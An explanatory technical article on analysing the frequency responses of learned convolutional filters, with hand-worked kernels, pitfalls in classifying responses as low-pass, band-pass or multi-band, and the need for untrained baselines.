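# Reading learned convolutional filters through their frequency response, and why the responses are often irregular

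## What does a convolutional filter do to the frequencies in its input?

A convolutional neural network is a model that processes images, sound and other regularly sampled data by sliding small arrays of numbers, called filters, across them. Training sets these numbers, and people usually learn little by looking at them directly. Signal processing, the branch of engineering that deals with recordings and images, reads a filter by working out which frequencies of the input it passes on and which it suppresses. In sound, frequency corresponds roughly to pitch. In an image, low frequencies are slow changes in brightness, such as a sky that darkens towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine texture and the crispness of edges.

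Learned filters often have irregular frequency responses. In *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) reported that filters learned from raw speech often take "noisy and incongruous multi-band shapes", whereas an engineer designing a filter by hand would normally aim for one clean band. Interpreting these shapes requires knowing what the layer computes and what a frequency response is.

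### What the layer computes

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum at each position in its input. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with a 3×3 image that holds the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order and a 2×2 array of weights whose rows are 0, 1 and 2, 3. At the top-left corner of the image, each weight multiplies the pixel beneath it, and the products add up to 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. One step to the right the sum is 25, and the two positions in the row below give 37 and 43, which completes the 2×2 output. The layer uses the same four weights at every position, so it needs very few weights however large the image is.

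Most inputs have more than one channel. A colour photograph has three (red, green and blue), while a mono recording has one. A kernel is the array of weights that links one input channel to one output channel, and a filter is the set of all the kernels that together produce one output channel. With a single input channel the two are the same, and many authors use the words interchangeably. PyTorch is a widely used deep-learning library. According to its documentation page *Conv2d*, a two-dimensional convolutional layer slides each kernel over its own input channel, adds up the results across channels, then adds one constant called the bias. PyTorch stores the weights in an array with four dimensions, for output channel, input channel, height and width. A first layer with 64 output channels and 7×7 kernels on colour photographs has 64 filters, 192 kernels and 9,408 weights.

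After the sum, the network usually applies an activation function, a simple nonlinear rule such as replacing every negative number with zero. Before that step, and ignoring the bias, the layer is linear and shift-invariant, which makes the frequency analysis possible. Linearity means that the output for a weighted sum of two inputs is the same weighted sum of their separate outputs. Shift-invariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, provided the filter moves one sample at a time. In the first layer the input is the raw recording or photograph, so the analysis directly describes what the weights do to the data. Deeper layers receive numbers that have already passed through an activation function.

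Convolutional filters are linear, shift-invariant systems, which signal engineers studied long before anyone trained one. Haider, Perfler and colleagues (2025), in *ISAC*, describe filter banks and linear convolutional layers as two names for the same class of operators. A kernel in machine learning is called an impulse response in signal processing, because an input of a single 1 among zeros produces the weights themselves as output. For sound, the weights form a one-dimensional list, and each weight is called a tap. Ravanelli and Bengio describe the first layer of a standard network on raw speech as a set of finite impulse response filters (filters with a limited number of taps) in which training can adjust every tap freely.

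### Convolution, correlation and the mirror image

For a one-dimensional input x and a filter h, the convolution is

y[n] = Σ h[k] x[n − k], summed over all taps k.

The output at position n is h[0] times the current sample, plus h[1] times the sample before it, plus h[2] times the one before that, and so on. In Haider and colleagues' formulation, a layer with stride d computes this sum only at every d-th position.

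Convolutional layers in deep-learning libraries don't compute exactly this operation. PyTorch's documentation states that its layer performs cross-correlation, which in one dimension is y[n] = Σ h[k] x[n + k] and differs from convolution only in that the weights run in the opposite direction. Dive into Deep Learning points out that this doesn't affect the trained network's outputs, because a layer that performed true convolution would learn the flipped kernel. However, someone who computes the frequency response of the stored weights with the textbook formula is, strictly speaking, analysing the mirror image of the filter that the network applies. Whether that matters depends on how reversing the weights changes the filter's effect on a wave.

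### A wave goes in, the same wave comes out

Take as input the wave x[n] = cos(ωn), where ω is the frequency in radians per sample. NYU's *Review of Linear Shift-invariant Systems Theory*, a set of course notes by Eero Simoncelli, substitutes this into the convolution sum and expands cos(ω(n − k)) with the usual rule for the cosine of a difference:

y[n] = Σ h[k] cos(ω(n − k)) = C cos(ωn) + S sin(ωn),

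where C = Σ h[k] cos(ωk) and S = Σ h[k] sin(ωk).

Neither C nor S depends on the position n. For a given filter and a given frequency they are two fixed numbers, and a cosine and a sine of the same frequency always add up to a single shifted cosine:

y[n] = A cos(ωn − φ), with A = √(C² + S²) and tan φ = S/C.

So the output is a wave of exactly the same frequency. The filter has multiplied its height by A and shifted it along by φ, and it can do nothing else to a steady wave. A, plotted against ω, is the magnitude response of the filter, and φ is its phase shift. It is convenient to pack both into one complex number,

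H(ω) = Σ h[k] e^(−iωk) = C − iS,

which is the frequency response. Its absolute value is A.

Flipping a kernel replaces k with −k. The cosine is the same at k and −k, so C does not change, but the sine changes sign, so S becomes −S. Since A contains only the squares of C and S, the magnitude response is unchanged and only the phase reverses sign. The same argument works in two dimensions. The difference between convolution and correlation therefore matters when studying phase, but not when plotting magnitudes. Shifting the whole kernel by a few samples also changes only the phase, so one can place the middle tap at k = 0 when calculating by hand.

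### The discrete Fourier transform and the highest frequency

Real inputs are not single waves, but any finite list of numbers is a sum of them. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) finds the sum. For a list x of length N it computes

X[q] = Σ x[n] e^(−i2πqn/N), for q = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

Each X[q] is a complex number. Its absolute value gives the amplitude of the wave that completes q cycles over the length of the list, and its angle gives the phase. Because the filter is linear, it acts on each wave in the sum separately, so the DFT of the output is the DFT of the input multiplied, frequency by frequency, by the DFT of the filter: Y[q] = H[q] X[q]. The NYU notes derive this result, the convolution theorem, for inputs that wrap around at the ends. If a layer pads its input with zeros instead, its output departs from this result near the borders.

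The DFT of the weights is thus the frequency response at N evenly spaced frequencies. A three-tap kernel gives only three values, so analysts add zeros to the kernel before the transform to sample the response at more frequencies. Conventions differ on scaling. MIT's signal-processing lecture *2D Fourier Transforms 2* (2025) puts a factor of 1/N in front of the sum. That factor should be left out for a filter, because with it the result is no longer the number by which the filter multiplies each wave.

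The highest frequency that a list of samples can represent is ω = π, a wave whose samples alternate +1, −1, +1, −1. A wave slightly above π has the same samples as one slightly below, because cos((2π − ω)n) = cos(ωn) for every whole number n. This limit is the Nyquist frequency, half the sampling rate. It is 8,000 hertz for a recording with 16,000 samples per second, and one cycle every two pixels for an image. The upper half of the DFT of a real-valued filter repeats the magnitudes of the lower half in reverse, so plots of the magnitude response normally run from 0 to π, or from 0 to half the sampling rate.

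A filter with several input channels has one kernel per channel, each with its own frequency response. At each frequency, the filter multiplies each channel by its kernel's response and adds the results, so the output depends on their phases as well as their magnitudes. For example, if two kernels both pass low frequencies strongly but one is the negative of the other, their outputs cancel when both channels carry the same signal.

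### Small kernels worked by hand

Start with the average of three neighbours, [1, 1, 1]/3. With the middle tap at k = 0, the two outer taps contribute e^(iω) + e^(−iω) = 2cos ω, and the response is

H(ω) = (1 + 2cos ω)/3.

A constant input has frequency zero, and there H = 1 because the average of equal numbers is the number itself. The response falls to zero at ω = 2π/3, where the wave repeats every three samples and so averages out exactly. At the Nyquist frequency the response is −1/3. For example, around a −1 in the alternating pattern, the filter averages +1, −1 and +1 to get +1/3. The filter is low-pass, meaning that it passes mainly low frequencies, although the fastest wave still gets through at a third of its amplitude with its sign reversed. *Linear Image Processing and Filtering* (Girod, 2013) treats the 5×5 average of an image in the same way and also labels it low-pass. The response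 of that filter along one axis, (1 + 2cos u + 2cos 2u)/5, reaches zero at 2π/5, and its magnitude then rises again to a smaller peak.

Now take [1, −2, 1]. The same steps give

H(ω) = 2cos ω − 2,

which is 0 for a constant input and −4 at the Nyquist frequency. This filter is high-pass. MIT's *Image Derivatives*, a chapter by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, obtains it by convolving the simple difference [1, −1] with itself. By the convolution theorem its magnitude must then be the square of the difference's magnitude, and it is: [1, −1] has magnitude 2 sin(ω/2), whose square is 2 − 2cos ω.

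The chapter also compares [1, −1] with the wider difference [1, 0, −1]/2. Both measure change, but their responses differ at high frequencies. The wider filter has magnitude sin ω, which is zero for a constant input, largest at ω = π/2, and zero again at the Nyquist frequency, because samples two places apart in the alternating pattern are equal. It is therefore a band-pass filter, which passes a middle range of frequencies and blocks both ends. Changing its minus sign to a plus gives the response cos ω, which passes both ends and blocks the middle, so even a three-tap filter can have a multi-band response.

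| Kernel | Magnitude at ω = 0 | at π/2 | at π (Nyquist) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1]/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | low-pass |
| [1, −1] | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | high-pass |
| [1, −2, 1] | 0 | 2 | 4 | high-pass |
| [1, 0, −1]/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | band-pass |
| [1, 0, 1]/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | multi-band |

The frequency response of a learned filter is calculated in the same way. Dive into Deep Learning trains a two-tap kernel, starting from random values, to reproduce the output of [1, −1] on a small black-and-white image. After ten updates, the PyTorch version has learned the taps 1.0528 and −0.9233. Its response to a constant input is the sum of the taps, about 0.13, whereas the response of [1, −1] is exactly 0. At the Nyquist frequency, its response is about 1.98 instead of 2. The learned filter is recognisably high-pass, but it lets through a little of a constant input. A run of the same exercise in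 another library reached a much lower error and learned 0.9895 and −0.9874, which sum to only 0.002. So in this toy case, the deviation from the response of [1, −1] mostly comes from unfinished training.

Images need two frequencies, u for change along the horizontal axis and v for change along the vertical. A wave in which both are non-zero runs diagonally. The response is the same sum as before, taken over both axes:

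H(u, v) = Σ Σ h[m, n] e^(−i(um + vn)).

The standard 3×3 Laplacian, a filter that responds to curvature in brightness, has the rows 0, 1, 0, then 1, −4, 1, then 0, 1, 0. The MIT chapter notes that it is [1, −2, 1] laid horizontally plus the same kernel laid vertically. The responses add as well:

H(u, v) = (2cos u − 2) + (2cos v − 2) = 2cos u + 2cos v − 4.

The Laplacian's response to a constant image is 0. At the highest diagonal frequency, u = v = π, the input is a checkerboard and the response is −8, because a pixel of +1 with four neighbours of −1 gives −4 − 4. The Laplacian is therefore high-pass in every direction, though not equally so. Vertical stripes at the Nyquist frequency (u = π, v = 0) get a response of −4, while a diagonal wave with the same spacing between its crests gets about −6.4. The chapter notes that the discrete filter treats all orientations only approximately alike,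 and at this spacing the two responses differ by a factor of about 1.6.

The Sobel filter, a classic edge detector, has the rows 1, 0, −1, then 2, 0, −2, then 1, 0, −1. It takes the wide difference horizontally and the smoothing average [1, 2, 1] vertically, so its response is a product:

H(u, v) = 2i sin u × (2 + 2cos v).

The chapter prints half this value because its difference filter includes the factor ½. The filter is band-pass along u, with zeros at both ends, and low-pass along v, where it falls from 4 to 0. Its magnitude peaks at 8 for vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels, and its response is zero for anything that is constant from left to right. A two-dimensional filter has a pass type along each direction, so calling this one "band-pass" would leave out its low-pass behavior along v.

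### Why interpretability researchers use it

Many methods for explaining what trained networks compute involve showing the network a collection of images and recording which ones excite a given unit, so the findings depend on the collection. A filter's frequency response can be computed from its weights alone. Because every input is a sum of waves, the response determines what the filter's linear step does to every possible input. If the phase is kept, the inverse transform recovers the weights exactly, so no information is lost.

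The NYU notes point out that a filter's behavior is often hard to predict from its raw weights, whereas its Fourier transform shows at a glance whether it removes high frequencies, for example, or keeps a central band. The hand-worked kernels are useful for describing learned filters because, according to the MIT chapter, filters similar to its derivatives and Laplacians emerge in networks trained on visual tasks. Ravanelli and Bengio go further and recommend inspecting learned filters for insight into what the network is learning. The algebra doesn't support so broad a reading, since it is exact only up to the activation function. But very little else about a trained network can be described exactly, and this description takes only one Fourier transform per kernel.

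## How is the frequency response of a trained filter computed and classified?

The frequency response of a kernel such as [1, −2, 1], with one input channel and nothing after it, is a single sum. A trained layer usually has several input channels, dozens or hundreds of filters, and a normalisation step after it. The analyst therefore has to make choices before and after the Fourier transform, and a careless choice can make the analyst label a multi-band filter "low-pass".

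### The procedure

1. Read the layer's weights from the saved network.
2. If batch normalisation directly follows the layer, fold in its scale. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each output channel, divides by a stored standard deviation √(σ² + ε), multiplies by a learned gain γ and adds a constant. After training these are all fixed numbers, so the step amounts to multiplying each filter by γ/√(σ² + ε).
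3. Decide which mixture of input channels the response should describe.
4. Add zeros to the kernel and take the DFT.
5. Plot the absolute value on a linear or a decibel scale.

In pseudocode, with `mix` holding one number per input channel:

```
# Sound: W is outputs × inputs × taps
W  = W * (gamma / sqrt(var + eps))[:, None, None]      # only if batch norm follows
h  = sum(mix[c] * W[:, c] for c in inputs)             # one list of taps per filter
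A  = abs(rfft(h, n=1024))                              # pads to 1,024, keeps 0 to Nyquist
dB = 20 * log10(A / A.max(axis=1, keepdims=True) + 1e-6)

# Images: W is outputs × inputs × height × width
W  = W * (gamma / sqrt(var + eps))[:, None, None, None]
h  = sum(mix[c] * W[:, c] for c in inputs)
A  = abs(fftshift(fft2(h, s=(64, 64)), axes=(-2, -1))) # zero frequency in the centre
```

The factor from batch normalisation is the same at every frequency, so it changes the height of a filter's response but not its shape. It matters when comparing the strength of different filters, or of trained and untrained ones. Leutenegger points out in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) that batch normalisation in an untrained network still has its starting statistics, so it leaves its input unchanged at evaluation. A trained network instead uses statistics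 accumulated from data. Two networks can therefore differ in gain for reasons unrelated to their convolutional weights.

On a decibel scale, half the peak magnitude is −6 dB and a hundredth is −40 dB. Leakage at a hundredth of the peak is invisible on a linear plot but visible on a decibel plot. However, the decibel scale also turns every narrow zero into a deep notch, which makes an ordinary response look rough. The small constant in the code keeps exact zeros from going to minus infinity. Both plots are correct, but a reader needs to know which scale is used before calling a filter noisy.

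A filter's weights are real numbers, so when its spectrum is plotted with zero frequency at the centre, every peak has a matching peak on the opposite side. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) therefore identifies a single-sinusoid filter by its two peaks and a mixture of two sinusoids by its four.

One can also measure a filter's response by feeding random noise into the trained network and recording the filter's output. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) does this for a model of brain recordings, using the power spectrum of one kernel's output as its frequency response. The thesis chose this method because its kernels have only two taps and their own spectra looked uninteresting. For taps a and b, the squared magnitude is a² + b² + 2ab cos ω, which can only rise or fall steadily from zero to the Nyquist frequency,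 or stay flat if a tap is zero. The noise method produces richer curves, but as the thesis acknowledges, they also contain the effect of all the earlier layers.

### Colour and other input channels

A colour filter adds up the outputs of its red, green and blue kernels, so it has a single frequency response curve only if we specify how the three channels vary together.

Plotting the three kernels separately shows how the filter responds when only one channel varies, as in a red pattern on black. In a brightness pattern, all three channels vary together, so the analyst adds the kernels with weights (1, 1, 1) and transforms the sum. The weights for colour differences are (1, −1, 0) for red against green and (1, 1, −2) for yellow against blue. Dividing these three sets of weights by √3, √2 and √6 respectively gives each set unit length. The squared responses for brightness and the two colour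 differences then add up to the same total as the squared responses of the three separate kernels.

The average of the three channels' magnitude responses describes a filter's behaviour only for inputs whose channels are phased so that all contributions add. For example, if the red kernel is [1, 1, 1]/3, the green kernel is its negative, and the blue kernel is zero, the average shows a low-pass filter. The filter is low-pass for red–green differences, but it does not respond to brightness, so its output for a grey photograph is zero everywhere.

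When the channels have no natural mixture, as with 64 channels from an earlier layer, a reasonable fallback is √(Σ|H_c|²), where H_c is the response of the kernel for channel c. This is the largest amplitude that any mixture of unit length could produce at a given frequency, so it is an upper limit and may be far from what the network's real inputs produce. For photographs, many pipelines divide each colour channel by its own standard deviation before the first layer. Dividing each kernel by its channel's standard deviation then gives the response to the original pixel values.

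### Why the kernel needs extra zeros

A filter with the five taps [1, 0, 0, 0, 1] adds each sample to the sample four places earlier. A five-point DFT, without zero-padding, evaluates its response at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 of the Nyquist frequency (the other two points repeat the magnitudes at 0.4 and 0.8). The magnitudes fall from 2 to 1.62 to 0.62, so the filter looks low-pass.

The full response is H(ω) = 1 + e^(−4iω), with magnitude 2|cos 2ω|. The magnitude has three peaks of height 2, at zero, half the Nyquist frequency and the Nyquist frequency, and it falls to zero at a quarter and three quarters of the Nyquist frequency. The filter is therefore multi-band, and the label was wrong. The five-point grid missed the zero at 0.25 and the peak at the Nyquist frequency. Its two samples above zero frequency were on the shoulder of the middle peak and near the zero at 0.75. Padding the filter with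 only three zeros gives an eight-point DFT with magnitudes 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 from zero to the Nyquist frequency.

The unpadded DFT treats the list of taps as a loop, so the last tap sits next to the first. On a loop, [1, 0, 0, 0, 1] is a shifted copy of [1, 1, 0, 0, 0], and a shift doesn't change magnitudes. The two filters therefore have identical five-point magnitudes, even though only [1, 1] is low-pass.

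Speech researchers routinely zero-pad kernels before the transform, which spaces the frequency points more closely but adds no information about the kernel. Palaz, Magimai-Doss and Collobert (2016), in *End-to-End Acoustic Modeling using Convolutional Neural Networks for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use a 1,024-point transform on 30-tap filters at 16,000 samples per second, so the points lie about 16 hertz apart instead of 533. They still warn of poor frequency resolution and ripples, because the filters span less than two milliseconds. von Platen, Zhang and Woodland (2019), in *Multi-Span Acoustic Modelling using Raw Waveform Signals*, describe their 50-tap kernels as "smoothed by zero-padding" before the transform. The padding makes the plotted curves look smoother but does not average anything.

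### Padding at the border of the input

Padding the input with zeros, unlike padding the kernel, makes the convolution theorem fail near the borders, because the theorem is exact only for circular convolution, where the input wraps around. For example, if a filter averages each value in a row of ones with its two neighbours, circular convolution gives 1 everywhere, but with a zero added at each end of the row, the first and last outputs are 2/3.

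Zero-padding matters more when the feature map (the grid of numbers that a layer receives or produces) is small. With a 3×3 kernel and one ring of zeros, the border makes up 124 of the 1,024 positions in a 32×32 map (12%) and 28 of the 64 positions in an 8×8 map (44%). *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation* (2022) extends the circular theorem to whole stacks of convolutional layers and includes zero-padding in the analysis. The experiments in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* include networks with circular convolutions, for which the multiplication rule holds exactly, and networks without padding.

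The kernel's frequency response still describes the output at every position far enough from the edge, but multiplying the two spectra does not correctly predict the whole output. To get the exact output, one can pad both input and kernel to at least the sum of their lengths minus one, multiply their spectra, and transform back.

### What the summaries leave out

Researchers reduce each response to a few numbers because hundreds of curves are too many to inspect one at a time. The taps [1, 0, 0, 0, 1] are a good test of these numbers. For each number, the table lists the value for these taps, along with a quite different filter that has the same value.

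| Summary | Value for [1, 0, 0, 0, 1] | Shared with |
|---|---|---|
| Peak frequency (lowest, if tied) | 0 | [1, 1], low-pass |
| Centre frequency, as the energy-weighted mean | half the Nyquist frequency | [1, 0, −1], band-pass |
| Share of energy in each quarter of the range | 25% each | [1], passes everything equally |
| Spectral flatness | 0.5 | [1, −1], high-pass |
| Zeros of the transfer function | ¼ and ¾ of the Nyquist frequency | only scaled or shifted copies |

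Peak frequency is the simplest summary of a filter's response and the least stable. *End-to-End Environmental Sound Classification using a 1D Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) defines a filter's "central frequency" as the DFT point with the highest peak and sorts 64 filters by it. This works for a filter with one clean band. For the test filter, however, changing the second tap from 0 to −0.01 moves the highest peak from zero to the Nyquist frequency, and changing it to +0.01 moves the peak back to zero. In images, a mixture of two sinusoids has the same problem, because a single peak location cannot describe both.

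*Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, sorts filters by peak frequency and breaks ties by the upper and lower 3 dB cutoffs, the points on either side of a peak where the magnitude has fallen to 71% of its peak value. The paper also plots the filters in their original order, which shows that neighbouring filters in its design have rising or falling centre frequencies, a pattern that sorting hides.

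A centre frequency and bandwidth are more informative than a peak, provided both are computed from the whole curve. The test filter's energy has its mean at half the Nyquist frequency and a standard deviation of 0.31 of the Nyquist frequency. The band-pass filter [1, 0, −1] has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.18, and a completely flat response has 0.29. A standard deviation as large as a flat filter's indicates that the centre frequency means little. The 3 dB rule does not reveal this problem, because when applied to the test filter's middle peak, it gives a band from 3/8 to 5/8 of the Nyquist frequency and ignores the other two peaks. *Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network From Raw Waveforms* (2016) estimates both quantities from the transformed weights and notes that a few of its filters have a "relatively unclear" centre frequency.

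Measuring the share of energy in each band avoids having to choose a single peak, but the result depends on where the bands begin and end, as the test filter's four equal quarters show. It can also depend on the transform. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altarac and Toews, 2025) uses the discrete cosine transform, which is related to the DFT but also includes waves that complete half a cycle across the kernel. A 3×3 kernel then has nine components, and the three lowest are a constant, a left-to-right slope and a top-to-bottom slope. Those three hold 79% of the energy of the learned 3×3 kernels in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50, two well-known image classifiers. The cosine transform counts the slopes as low-frequency, but along its own direction each slope is [1, 0, −1], which the padded DFT shows to be band-pass. The high shares therefore don't establish that most of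 these kernels are low-pass.

Complex-valued filters need a different classification because their responses at positive and negative frequencies may not mirror each other. *Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition* (2017) reports that the ratio of energy at negative frequencies to energy at positive frequencies averaged 0.26 over 40 learned filters. Most of the filters with substantial negative-frequency energy responded most strongly between 1,000 and 3,000 hertz.

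Spectral flatness is the geometric mean of the squared magnitudes divided by their arithmetic mean. It equals 1 for a filter that passes all frequencies equally and falls towards 0 as energy concentrates. It does not show where the energy lies or how many separate bands it occupies. For example, any filter with exactly two equal taps scores 0.5, however far apart the taps are. Flatness also drops to zero if the response is exactly zero at a single grid point. The peak-to-mean ratio that Leutenegger uses avoids this problem, but it does not show where the energy lies either.

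Comparing entire spectra postpones the loss of detail. Palaz and colleagues divide each magnitude spectrum by its sum, so that it can be handled like a probability distribution, and then measure the distance between two filters m and n as

d(F_m, F_n) = ½ [D(F_m‖F_n) + D(F_n‖F_m)], where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(u) ln(P(u)/Q(u)).

They used this distance to look for counterparts between networks trained on English, German and French speech, and found similar filters across all three, with some differences in the balance between frequency ranges. A clustering algorithm can use the same kind of distance to sort filters into groups without predefined labels, though the analyst still chooses the distance and often the number of groups. Because this distance compares spectra point by point, two narrow peaks that are close but don't overlap can be as far apart as peaks at opposite ends of the spectrum. Clustering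 also produces groups when given random filters.

The z-transform replaces e^(iω) with a general complex number z, which turns a filter into the polynomial H(z) = Σ h[k] z^(−k), called its transfer function. On the circle |z| = 1, the transfer function equals the frequency response. Its zeros explain where the response dips. The test filter's two dips and their mirror images come from the four zeros of 1 + z^(−4), which all lie on that circle. A filter with K taps has at most K − 1 zeros, which limits how many separate bands a short filter can have. *Understanding convolutional neural networks through Z-transform* (Togawa and Jin'no, 2025) uses transfer functions to work out which frequency bands the kernels of four pre-trained image networks respond to. In two dimensions, the zeros of a polynomial generally form curves instead of separate points, so a list of zeros is mainly useful for sound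 filters.

### Adding up a whole filter bank

The cumulative frequency response summarises all the filters of a layer at once. Palaz and colleagues define it, for their bank of 80 filters, as

F_cum(u) = Σ F_n(u), summed over n = 1, …, 80, with F_n(u) = |H_n(u)| / Σ_v |H_n(v)|,

where u and v run over the 512 points of each magnitude spectrum. Every filter contributes a total of 1, so a filter with tiny weights that the network hardly uses counts as much as the strongest.

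Other authors use the same name but a different normalisation. Sarkar, Wierucka and colleagues (2025), in *On feature representations for marmoset vocal communication analysis*, divide each transform by its Euclidean norm (the square root of its summed squares) before adding up 128 filters. If a filter passes B points equally and blocks the rest, its height in the sum is 1/B with the formula of Palaz and colleagues and 1/√B with that of Sarkar and colleagues, so broad filters count for more in the second sum. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet*, describe their curve as the sum of all the filters. The curve is higher for an ordinary network than for their own constrained design, and they take this as a sign that the ordinary network's filters are less selective. Without normalisation, larger weights would also raise the curve.

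The summed response doesn't show which filters respond to which frequencies, however it is normalised. For example, a bank might contain the low-pass filter [1, 1] and the high-pass filter [1, −1]. Their magnitudes are 2cos(ω/2) and 2sin(ω/2), and the sum is highest at half the Nyquist frequency, where neither filter peaks. Adding the squared magnitudes instead gives a flat line. A peak in a cumulative response therefore doesn't prove that any filter peaks there, and a smooth total may come from irregular individual responses. The energy profile, described later, is based on the sum of squares.

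In an earlier paper from the same group, *Analysis of CNN-based Speech Recognition System using Raw Speech as Input*, Palaz, Magimai.-Doss and Collobert fed in the centre frame of each occurrence of a vowel and recorded which filter gave the largest output. They then averaged the responses of the five filters that did so most often, weighting each by how often it did. For the vowel in "see", the five shares were 0.28, 0.23, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.08. This method leaves out filters that the vowel rarely excites, but its result depends on the recordings as well as the weights. The 2016 paper also uses each filter's actual output, multiplying it by the filter's complex transform. It takes the absolute value only after adding up these products, so phase affects the result and filters can cancel each other.

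### No agreed threshold

Researchers seem to have no agreed threshold for calling a learned filter "low-pass" or "band-pass", and mostly judge from plots. *DFReg* (2025), which proposes a way of regularising a network's weights, describes first-layer filters as "primarily low-pass" because their two-dimensional spectra have bright centres. Ravanelli and Bengio likewise use "noisy" and "multi-band" to describe curves. The 3 dB convention from engineering defines where a band ends, but only after someone has judged that the filter has a band.

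The choice of cutoff can change a filter's label. The three-neighbour average [1, 1, 1]/3 has a magnitude response at the Nyquist frequency that is a third of its peak, or −9.5 dB. With a cutoff of 3 dB below the peak, the filter has one band and is low-pass. With a cutoff of 10 dB, it also has a band at the highest frequencies, so it is multi-band. Others can't reproduce a percentage of "multi-band filters" without knowing the cutoff, the transform length and how channels were treated. Reporting the count at two or three cutoffs would be better still, since a finding that appears at only one of them is probably an artifact of the cutoff.

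### Why the count needs untrained filters beside it

Even with a precise classification rule, the counts in each category need a baseline, because random weights also fall into these categories, and in unequal shares. Two independent random taps with symmetric distributions have the same sign half of the time, so half of all untrained two-tap kernels are low-pass, half are high-pass and none is band-pass. With three independent Gaussian taps, the squared magnitude is a quadratic in cos ω, and its highest peak lies strictly between zero and the Nyquist frequency in about 40% of kernels and at each end in about 30%. So if 40% of a layer's three-tap kernels peak in the middle, that is no evidence that the layer learned anything about middle frequencies. The baseline must also have the same kernel size, because comparing this layer with a layer of two-tap kernels would only measure the difference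 in length.

In images, geometry biases the classification towards high frequencies. The frequencies within half the Nyquist distance of the centre cover only π/16, or about 20%, of the square spectrum. An untrained filter with independent weights of equal variance therefore has, on average, about 80% of its energy outside that circle. If a trained layer has 70% "high-frequency energy", training has moved its filters towards low frequencies, although the figure might be misread as showing that they respond mainly to fine detail.

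A baseline also helps in interpreting the figures of Frija-Altarac and Toews. Independent random weights spread their energy evenly over the nine cosine components on average, so the lowest three would hold 33%, clearly less than the reported 79% and 62%. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) includes this comparison in its plots. It projects 3×3 filters onto nine patterns ordered from low to high frequency and draws each layer's starting values as a dotted line beside the trained ones, so a reader can see which layers training changed.

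Fitting a template instead of counting peaks still requires a comparison with untrained kernels. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) fits an oriented band-pass formula to every filter of three image networks by least squares and takes the small residual errors as evidence that all layers learn such filters. But a flexible formula can closely fit many arrays of nine numbers, so the errors are evidence about training only to the extent that untrained kernels of the same size fit worse.

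Leutenegger trained a small network with three convolutional layers on 8,000 tiny photographs, using backpropagation and three alternative learning rules, and compared the first-layer filters with those of an untrained network. The ratio of the highest point to the mean in the filters' spectra was 1.99 ± 0.52 for backpropagation and 1.73 ± 0.45 for the untrained network. One of the alternatives, predictive coding, matched the untrained network to two decimals. Filters in all five conditions also showed patches of opposing colours, which a viewer might have mistaken for learned structure. The network is far too small for these results to be generalized to large ones, but without the untrained condition, a ratio of 1.99 would have looked like an effect of training.

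The best baseline is the same network's weights saved before the first training step, because the starting distribution matters as well as the size. Two of Leutenegger's learning rules began from random weights about 2.4 times larger than the rest, so the untrained network is a matched control only for backpropagation and predictive coding. This difference in scale affects raw magnitudes but not ratios or normalised spectra. Any baseline has to go through the same channel mixture, padding, normalisation and cutoff as the trained filters.

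## What do the first-layer filters of image networks let through?

The first layer of an image classifier usually contains some oriented band-pass filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction, and others that are harder to label. The standard example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used to win the 2012 ImageNet competition in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Its first layer slides 11×11 kernels over the red, green and blue channels with a stride of 4.

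### Stripes, colour blobs and the rest

*On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) shows the 64 first-layer filters of a trained AlexNet next to their spectra. Many of the filters look like stripes, with weights that oscillate in one direction and stay roughly constant in the other. The spectrum of such a filter has two bright spots, placed symmetrically about the centre. Every real-valued filter has a symmetric spectrum, but these filters are distinctive because their energy is concentrated in two places. The direction from the centre to a spot is the direction in which the stripes alternate, and the distance is their frequency. A filter with vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels has its spots on the horizontal axis, halfway to the Nyquist frequency.

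Researchers call these filters Gabor-like, after the physicist Dennis Gabor. Leterme and colleagues counted 26 of them among the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer (41%). They counted 22 of 64 (34%) in ResNet-34, a later classifier whose first layer uses 7×7 kernels and a stride of 2.

They also measured how concentrated the energy of the counted filters is. For each filter, they averaged the three colour kernels, removed one of the two mirror-image spots, and found the square window that held the largest share of the remaining energy. In AlexNet, the window was a quarter of the Nyquist frequency wide and held 67% of the energy on average, while covering only 3% of the remaining half-spectrum. In ResNet-34, the window was twice as wide and held 76% on average, while covering 12.5%. An untrained filter spreads its energy evenly on average, and even a well-placed window would hold far less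 than two-thirds of it, so training has clearly shaped these filters.

Most of the energy outside the window is an unavoidable result of the kernels' size, not of anything odd about the weights. Leterme and colleagues considered this energy quite high, especially for AlexNet. But even a plain wave of constant height that fills an 11×11 kernel puts only about 77% of its energy inside the AlexNet window, and one that fills a 7×7 kernel puts about 82% inside the ResNet-34 window.

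The other 38 AlexNet filters include blobs of colour and arrays with no clear form. A colour blob might have positive weights in red and negative weights in blue, with hardly any oscillation across the kernel, so it is low-pass for the difference between those colours. Leterme and colleagues averaged the red, green and blue kernels of each striped filter, which suits those filters because most of them look nearly grey. If a colour blob's three kernels nearly cancel, averaging them would erase the blob almost completely.

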